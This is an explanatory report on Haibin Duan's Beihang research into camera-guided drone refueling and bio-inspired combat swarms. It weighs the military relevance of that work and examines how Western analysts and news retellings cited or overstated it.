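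Ordinary navigation sensors are not accurate enough for the final approach to a refueling drogue. Satellite positions can be off by a metre or more, and a drogue is usually less than a metre across. Inertial sensors calculate position by adding up measured accelerations, so their errors grow with time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after a minute. Beihang University's *Bionic visual navigation control system and method thereof* (2019), a patent application for drogue refueling, gives this drift as one reason to use cameras at close range. In it, Duan, Sun and colleagues combine camera navigation with a controller for the receiver's relative position.

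### From a camera image to a steering command

The first task is to find the target in the image. In an early laboratory system, Duan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hardware-in-loop simulation platform for UAV autonomous aerial refueling based on computer vision*, put light-emitting diodes on the drogue so that a camera could pick it out. For boom refueling, Duan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A binocular vision-based UAVs autonomous aerial refueling platform*, painted red markers on the receiver instead. Their software keeps regions of the right colour and size, and checks their shape with

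$$C = \frac{4\pi S}{p^2},$$

where $S$ is a region's area and $p$ its perimeter. A perfect circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79, so a threshold between them would reject a square red patch.

Detecting markers by colour and shape can fail when part of the aircraft hides a marker or a stray bright spot looks like one. Duan, Xin and Chen tried to make detection more reliable with a filter modelled on the eagle's sensitivity to contrast. *Biologically eagle-eye and midbrain mechanism-based saliency detection of UAV aerial refueling targets* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2023) also draws on the eagle's visual system to make refueling targets stand out from the background.

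The group has also used machine learning for the drogue. Exaly's *Haibin Duan publications by year* lists a 2020 paper that combines a cascade of AdaBoost classifiers with a convolutional neural network. AdaBoost builds a strong classifier from many simple tests, and a cascade starts with the tests that need the least computing to discard most of the image quickly. A convolutional network learns visual features from examples, which takes more computing but can distinguish objects that simple tests confuse.

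Once the software has found the markers, it has to work out the receiver's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the cameras. In the 2016 system there are seven markers, and the computer knows where each one sits on the aircraft. It first matches the spots in the image to the markers by finding the pairing with the smallest total distance from their predicted places. It then looks for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that minimize

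$$\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\left\|(I-V_i^c)(RP_i+t-t^c)\right\|^2.$$

$P_i$ is the position of marker $i$ on the receiver and $t^c$ is the position of camera $c$, so the second bracket is the line from the camera to where the marker should be. $V_i^c$ keeps the part of that line that lies along the camera's actual line of sight to the marker, and $I - V_i^c$ keeps the rest. If the pose is right and the images are perfect, every marker lies on its line of sight and the sum is zero.

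The program then projects the markers back into the image and compares them with the spots it detected. If this reprojection error is 20 or more, it discards the new pose and sends the receiver the previous one. If the unit is pixels and the camera is the same as in the group's other 2016 flights, an error of 20 corresponds to about 11 centimetres sideways at 5 metres. The rule protects the aircraft from a sudden false reading, but during a run of bad images the aircraft would be steering by an outdated pose.

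The receiver uses the pose to hold its place. Duan, Li and colleagues do this with an artificial potential field, in which the contact position attracts the receiver and nearby obstacles repel it. A PID controller, the type PIO tuned in the formation example, handles the motion of each aircraft. If the tanker uses a boom, it can then make the last correction by moving the tube, whereas a drogue requires the receiver to move the whole aircraft.

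### The 2016 refueling flights

Duan, Li and colleagues tested this chain outdoors with two multirotor drones at a height of about 10 metres, in strong and poor light. The tanker had eight rotors and carried two cameras, a small computer and a two-metre mock boom moved by three servo motors. The receiver had six rotors. Satellite and inertial navigation guided the aircraft to within about 5 metres of each other, and then the cameras took over.

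The boom kept pointing at the markers as the two aircraft moved, which shows that detection, pose estimation and boom control could run together in flight. But the downwash from the tanker's rotors prevented the receiver from flying close, and the paper reports neither contact nor any transfer of fuel. Science China Press nevertheless publicized the work with *Binocular vision-based UAVs autonomous aerial refueling platform* (2016), a press release whose headline also includes "pilots are no longer needed". The flights support only the claim that a drone can track another drone with cameras and aim a tube at it from a few metres away.

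In a companion study of the vision system, *Verification of monocular and binocular pose estimation algorithms*, Li and Duan (2016) used an eight-rotor DJI S1000 as the tanker and a quadrotor as the receiver. The tanker's computer processed about 10 images a second, and a human pilot could control the aircraft by radio. They compared five algorithms on the same 100 images from a flight, which cover about 10 seconds at that rate.

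| Algorithm | Cameras | Result in flight |
|---|---|---|
| EPnP | one | small but constant error, usually acceptable |
| GLSDC | one | reliable most of the time, unstable in some images |
| LHM | two | best of the two-camera methods |
| Least squares | two | unstable, with few usable results |
| Absolute orientation | two | accurate on the ground, poor in the air |

The one-camera methods did better on average than the two-camera methods. Two cameras should help with judging distance, but only if the computer has their exact positions and angles relative to each other. Li and Duan suspect that vibration moved the cameras during flight, though they say poor calibration is also possible. All five algorithms had worked on the ground, so the fault appeared only in the air.

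The comparison still can't show how accurate any of the methods was, because Li and Duan did not know the true distance between the aircraft. They relied partly on the reprojection error, which measures how well a pose agrees with the image, but a badly calibrated camera can produce a wrong pose that agrees well. They also set errors above 100 to zero in their plot, so the worst failures look like perfect results. A precise external measurement of the distance would have let them check each method's accuracy.

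*A binocular vision-based measuring system for UAVs autonomous aerial refueling* (Deng, Xian and Duan, 2016) describes a similar system for measuring the pose of one rotorcraft from another. All three papers leave out the central difficulty of drogue refueling, since their platform has no hose, no basket and no receiver pushing air ahead of it at high speed.

The group's drogue work mainly models those effects. The hardware-in-the-loop platform pairs a real camera with equations for the drogue, the tanker's wake and disturbances in the air. The group reports that the approach is feasible in the laboratory, but this result depends on how well the equations match a real hose. Du and colleagues tested their own hose system in flight between two drones. Their controller coordinates height and speed, because a receiver that accelerates towards the basket also tends to climb or sink. They used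 YOLOv4, a neural network for detecting objects, to find the basket.

Duan's group was still refining the measurement step almost a decade after its flights. In *Pose Measurement Method of Autonomous Aerial Refueling for UAV* (2025), Wang, Deng and colleagues combine PIO with an optimizer named after Harris's hawk, and treat precise pose measurement as necessary for safe docking. Duan, Xin and Chen had written in 2019 that vision-based refueling between drones remained difficult in real environments.

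### Shared methods, separate tests

For the control system, refueling is a demanding form of formation flight. In both, one aircraft must hold a set position relative to another in disturbed air. Duan, Li and colleagues call the part that guides their receiver a formation controller.

The overlap extends to how the group deals with wakes. Beihang University's list of PIO papers includes a 2022 model of wake vortices in close formation flight and a 2023 controller for the same task. It also includes a 2022 controller for the hose and drogue. Both controllers use active disturbance rejection. This method starts from a simple model of motion,

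$$\ddot{y} = f + bu,$$

where $\ddot{y}$ is the acceleration, $u$ the control input and $b$ its strength. Everything the engineer can't model well, including gusts and the wake, goes into $f$. The controller estimates $f$ from the aircraft's measured motion and cancels it by setting $u = (u_0 - \hat{f})/b$, where $\hat{f}$ is the estimate and $u_0$ the acceleration it wants. If the receiver needs to accelerate to the right at 0.2 metres per second squared and the wake is pushing it left at 0.5, the controller asks for 0.7.

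The engineer doesn't need an exact model of the wake, but the estimate always lags a little. The lag may not matter much in steady formation flight, though it matters more in the last metre before docking, where the bow wave builds up quickly. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, a camera system that processes 10 images a second gets a new position only every 10 centimetres.

No known flight test published by the group combines refueling with swarm combat. Duan's book is the most likely place to find a flight that combines formation control and combat because, according to its preface, some techniques from the chapters on formation, obstacle avoidance and confrontation were tested in simulation and outdoor flights. The preface does not specify which techniques flew. The book's two hawk-pigeon battles, one with forces spread around a base and one with them massed on one side, both appear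 under the heading of simulation analysis.

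## What is the military relevance, and how do Western analysts cite the work?

Duan's hawk-pigeon battles seem to have taken place only in computer simulations, but their military purpose is plain from the research itself, without relying on Beihang's reputation. Beihang's 2021 patent application describes a simulated attack on a base, and Zhang and Duan's path planner rewards flight that is hard to detect. It is much less clear whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use any of the results.

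### Ties to the armed forces and the defence industry

Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a nickname for seven universities with long-standing ties to China's armed forces and arms industry. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, where Duan studied, is another. Beihang is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it export-controlled goods and technology.

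Beihang's work on military drones predates Duan. Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, traces it to the early 1960s, when the university, then called the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, began to develop a radio-controlled target aircraft and a high-altitude reconnaissance drone.

All of this applies to any Beihang researcher, but Duan's co-authors are more specific evidence of his work's military relevance. His 2024 review of bird-inspired swarms has co-authors at the PLA's Army Engineering University. He has also published with engineers from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, and from the Shenyang aircraft design institute, which designs fighters.

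These papers show that military and industry engineers know Duan's work and thought the subject worth their time. They don't show who funded the research or whether anyone used the methods in an aircraft. A former student who joins a design institute may list it as an affiliation on a paper about earlier work. A review article is even weaker evidence, because it mainly collects existing research and its co-authors need not build anything together.

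Much of the group's work also has civilian uses. A rule that steers a quadrotor between obstacles could help a rescue team or a delivery company, and outside groups have used PIO for tasks such as wastewater treatment. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that CETC sees both defense and civilian markets for swarms. The civilian case is weaker for the hawk-pigeon contests. Protecting an airport from stray drones is about the closest civilian equivalent, and it wouldn't require 50 defenders against 50 attackers.

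### What analysts wrote before 2026

In *Swarms at War* (2017), published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, the analyst Elsa Kania reviewed patents on drone swarms and listed seven organisations, including Beihang, that appeared to be developing such swarms. She warned that the list was probably incomplete.

Kania also found that a national defence laboratory fund had agreed to support a Beihang project on decision-making and control for advanced drones, including their cooperation with crewed aircraft. Duan later wrote a book on such cooperation, so the project could have involved his group. But Kania names no researchers, and other Beihang groups work on similar problems. Neither her text nor her notes mention Duan or PIO, which was then three years old.

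In 2023 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force, published a more systematic survey of Chinese swarm patents. Its researchers started with 493 records and kept 371. Fifteen of these, or about 4%, were applications from Beihang. They found only two inventions that used emergent coordination, in which group behaviour arises from simple local rules without a central plan. Both used rules based on ant colonies.

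That result is surprising, given how much Duan's group had published on pigeons by 2023. The search phrase may partly explain it. The institute searched for 无人机群 ("drone group"), but Duan's patents use 无人机集群 ("drone cluster"), which means nearly the same thing. Because the second phrase has an extra character, 集, in the middle, an exact search for the first would miss any document that used only the second.

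The survey may still have found Duan's patents. Some databases split Chinese text into words and would match both phrases, and a patent can use the shorter phrase somewhere in its text. The researchers could also have found the 2021 hawk-pigeon application and put it in another category, since its method uses a payoff matrix as well as local rules to choose strategies. Repeating the search with both phrases would settle the question, but until then the figure of two is a poor guide to how much Chinese swarm research draws on animals.

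Ditter's 2025 study covers what Chinese military writers want swarms to do, especially in a war over Taiwan. None of its 80 notes cites Duan, and it mentions Beihang only in its account of the 1960s. Ditter quotes a 2022 Chinese article that lists the main organisations in swarm research. The article names three military institutions (the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the Air Force Engineering University) and refers more generally to research institutes in the aviation and shipbuilding industries.

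Duan is absent from Ditter's study partly because it draws on PLA journals, defence-industry journals and official media, while Duan publishes much of his work in academic engineering journals. His absence is therefore weak evidence that the PLA has no interest in him. But it suggests that Western research on Chinese military thinking has made little use of the engineering papers, which would show how far the algorithms have progressed.

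In 2021, three Chinese authors cited by Ditter wrote that their country had fallen behind because its swarm research had concentrated on large formations and their control, while the United States had moved on to combat missions. Much of Duan's work on formations fits that description. The hawk-pigeon contests look more like what the three authors wanted.

### The Wall Street Journal report

Duan's name reached a general Western audience through the Wall Street Journal article of January 24, 2026. The blog post *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026) credits the article to Josh Chin and cites the version on the front page of the January 26 print edition. That version had a different headline, so a reader could easily mistake the two for separate reports.

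According to Inbox.lv's retelling, the article names Duan as the professor who led the hawk-pigeon modelling. This links him to the five-against-five result much more firmly than BGR's reference to engineers at Beihang does. The retelling doesn't identify the patent, though, and the lead researcher on a model may not be the first inventor on every resulting patent.

The article also mentions a talk that Duan gave at a drone conference in Beijing "in July". The article appeared in January 2026, so the talk must date from July 2025, when Duan spoke to Huanqiu at such a conference. He said that Chinese researchers were also imitating the eyes of eagles and fruit flies to help drones perceive their surroundings.

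According to the article, Chinese defence companies, military institutes and universities with military ties had published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the beginning of 2022. The figure for the United States was about 60, including at least 10 filed by Chinese organisations.

The ratio exaggerates any Chinese lead in working technology. A patent application doesn't require a flight test. Chinese universities have long rewarded staff for patents, so a Beihang professor has reasons to file that an engineer at an American defence company may not. American work may also be secret. A count can also depend on the search phrase, which may have been a problem in the 2023 survey. The 930 applications are good evidence that many Chinese institutions with military ties work on swarms, but little evidence of how well the swarms fight.

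Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main challenge was getting such algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat. Duan's publications support his caution. Duan's group has flown a few aircraft in formation and around obstacles, but its published hawk-pigeon results come from simulations.

### How the retellings changed the story

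Other outlets soon repeated the article, and several changed it in important ways. The Trumpet's *China trains drones to fight like animals*, which also discusses Bible prophecy, calls the pigeons doves. The mistake is understandable, since the Chinese word 鸽 covers both birds. But Duan's hawk-pigeon model is different from the well-known "hawk-dove" model in evolutionary game theory, in which animals either fight over food or back down.

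The Trumpet calls the five-against-five contest a simulation, and the blog post describes Chinese work on "simulating clashes between drone swarms in real time". Both accounts are second-hand, but they are further evidence that no drones flew.

*China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, makes a more serious change. Its AI-generated summary describes the animal-inspired swarms as "actively tested and deployed". Nothing in the public record shows that the PLA has deployed a swarm that uses Duan's hawk-pigeon rules. The OECD states that such entries don't represent its official views, but a reader who cites the database may not notice.

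eWeek's *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* makes the same leap by putting two subjects side by side. It describes research on hawks, wolves and coyotes at a university with military links, and then goes straight on to "the drone systems, known as Swarm I and Swarm II", which can launch hundreds of drones. A reader would naturally conclude that the launchers use the university's animal models. No known public source supports that.

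### Who demonstrated China's swarms?

China has shown real swarms in public since at least 2016, most of them from CETC.

| Date | What China showed | Organisation | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 67 small fixed-wing drones in formation | CETC, with Tsinghua University and a private company | China Brief |
| June 2017 | 119 fixed-wing drones launched by catapult | CETC | China Brief |
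| 2020 | A vehicle that launches 48 fixed-wing drones, and launches from a helicopter | CETC | Ditter |
| May 2021 | A launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones | CETC | Ditter |
| July 2021 | Small rotary-wing drones leading an island-landing exercise | An amphibious brigade of the PLA's 73rd Group Army | Ditter |
| March 2026 | The Atlas swarm system, from launch vehicle to command vehicle | State television's military channel | Liang |

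The 2021 exercise came closest to military use. According to a Chinese defence magazine that Ditter cites, some of the drones scouted, some jammed and some made suicide attacks. The exercise was staged, though, and state television did not say how many drones took part.

Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. On March 25, 2026, state television broadcast what it presented as the first demonstration of the whole process. No known public source links Atlas, or any of the earlier systems in the table, to Duan or to PIO. The nearest connection is Duan's co-authors at CETC, but CETC is a very large company, and a shared paper doesn't show what software the company's drones run.

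In a September 2026 article reported by Liang, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned that hundreds of drones in the air may look impressive without being effective in combat. Its criteria for swarms include survivability, situational awareness, and planning and decision-making. Duan's hawk-pigeon work mainly addresses planning and decision-making. It does much less to test survival under jamming, and a simulation that supplies the enemy's position leaves out most of the problem of awareness.

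The group's combat scenarios also match only part of what PLA writers want. In the Chinese articles that Ditter summarizes, swarms watch enemy positions, carry supplies, draw enemy radars away from the main attack, jam communications and strike strongpoints. Drones that fight other drones appear mainly as one defence against enemy swarms, alongside lasers, microwave weapons, missiles and guns. A working hawk-pigeon controller would be useful there, but it would have to compete with weapons that don't need to chase each target.

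PLA engineers also run simulations. In a 2024 study that Ditter describes, a team led by an army engineer simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using named Chinese drone models launched from mainland bases. Beyond a certain number and variety of drones, adding more did not necessarily improve the result. The study is much closer to operational planning than a contest between red and blue around a single base.

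### What do the papers and patents prove?

Analysts have reasonable grounds for taking the academic work seriously. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) calls data from China's civilian drone companies and research institutes "a treasure trove" for assessing the country's future military technology. The PLA publishes little about its weapons, but engineers publish equations, test conditions and the names of their colleagues. China's national strategy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages the PLA to look for civilian advances that it can use.

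Duan writes openly about combat, has co-authors in the PLA and the arms industry, and works on problems that military planners have asked researchers to solve. According to China Brief, the Central Military Commission's procurement office had listed self-organizing drone swarms as a topic for research funding by 2016. The PLA could also benefit without using any of Duan's algorithms, because his group trains students to design swarm controllers and the arms industry can hire them.

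The opposing view is that this is academic work with no demonstrated route into a weapon. Professors in many countries describe military uses to attract grants, and a published combat simulation may lead only to another paper. It would also be odd to publish a method in full if it were about to enter service. Wu Minwen, a PLA colonel whom Ditter quotes, warns that opponents could decipher the algorithms that control a swarm, and wants stronger encryption. Duan's rules, modelled on how hawks choose their prey, are already public, so a military that used them unchanged would make its algorithms easier to decipher.

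Kania describes a research institute for intelligent equipment that the North China University of Technology set up with a private company in 2016. Its supporters included the navy's equipment research institute, the army's equipment department and a named unit of the Rocket Force. No comparable military link is public for Duan's swarm work. The evidence therefore supports treating his papers as a sign of what Chinese engineers can do and what the PLA might want, but not as a description of weapons it has.

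A count of Beihang's swarm papers or patents mixes Duan's work with that of several other groups, some of which may be closer to the military than he is. For example, *Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments*, by Xiang, Dong and colleagues, has authors from four Beihang units, including Duan's own school, as well as from Tsinghua and the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. Duan is not one of them.

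Contracts would be better evidence than papers or patents, because they show what the military has paid for. CSET has analysed 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices that China published in 2023 and 2024. Searching them for Duan's laboratory, or for companies that license its patents, would directly test the link to the military, although secret contracts would not appear.
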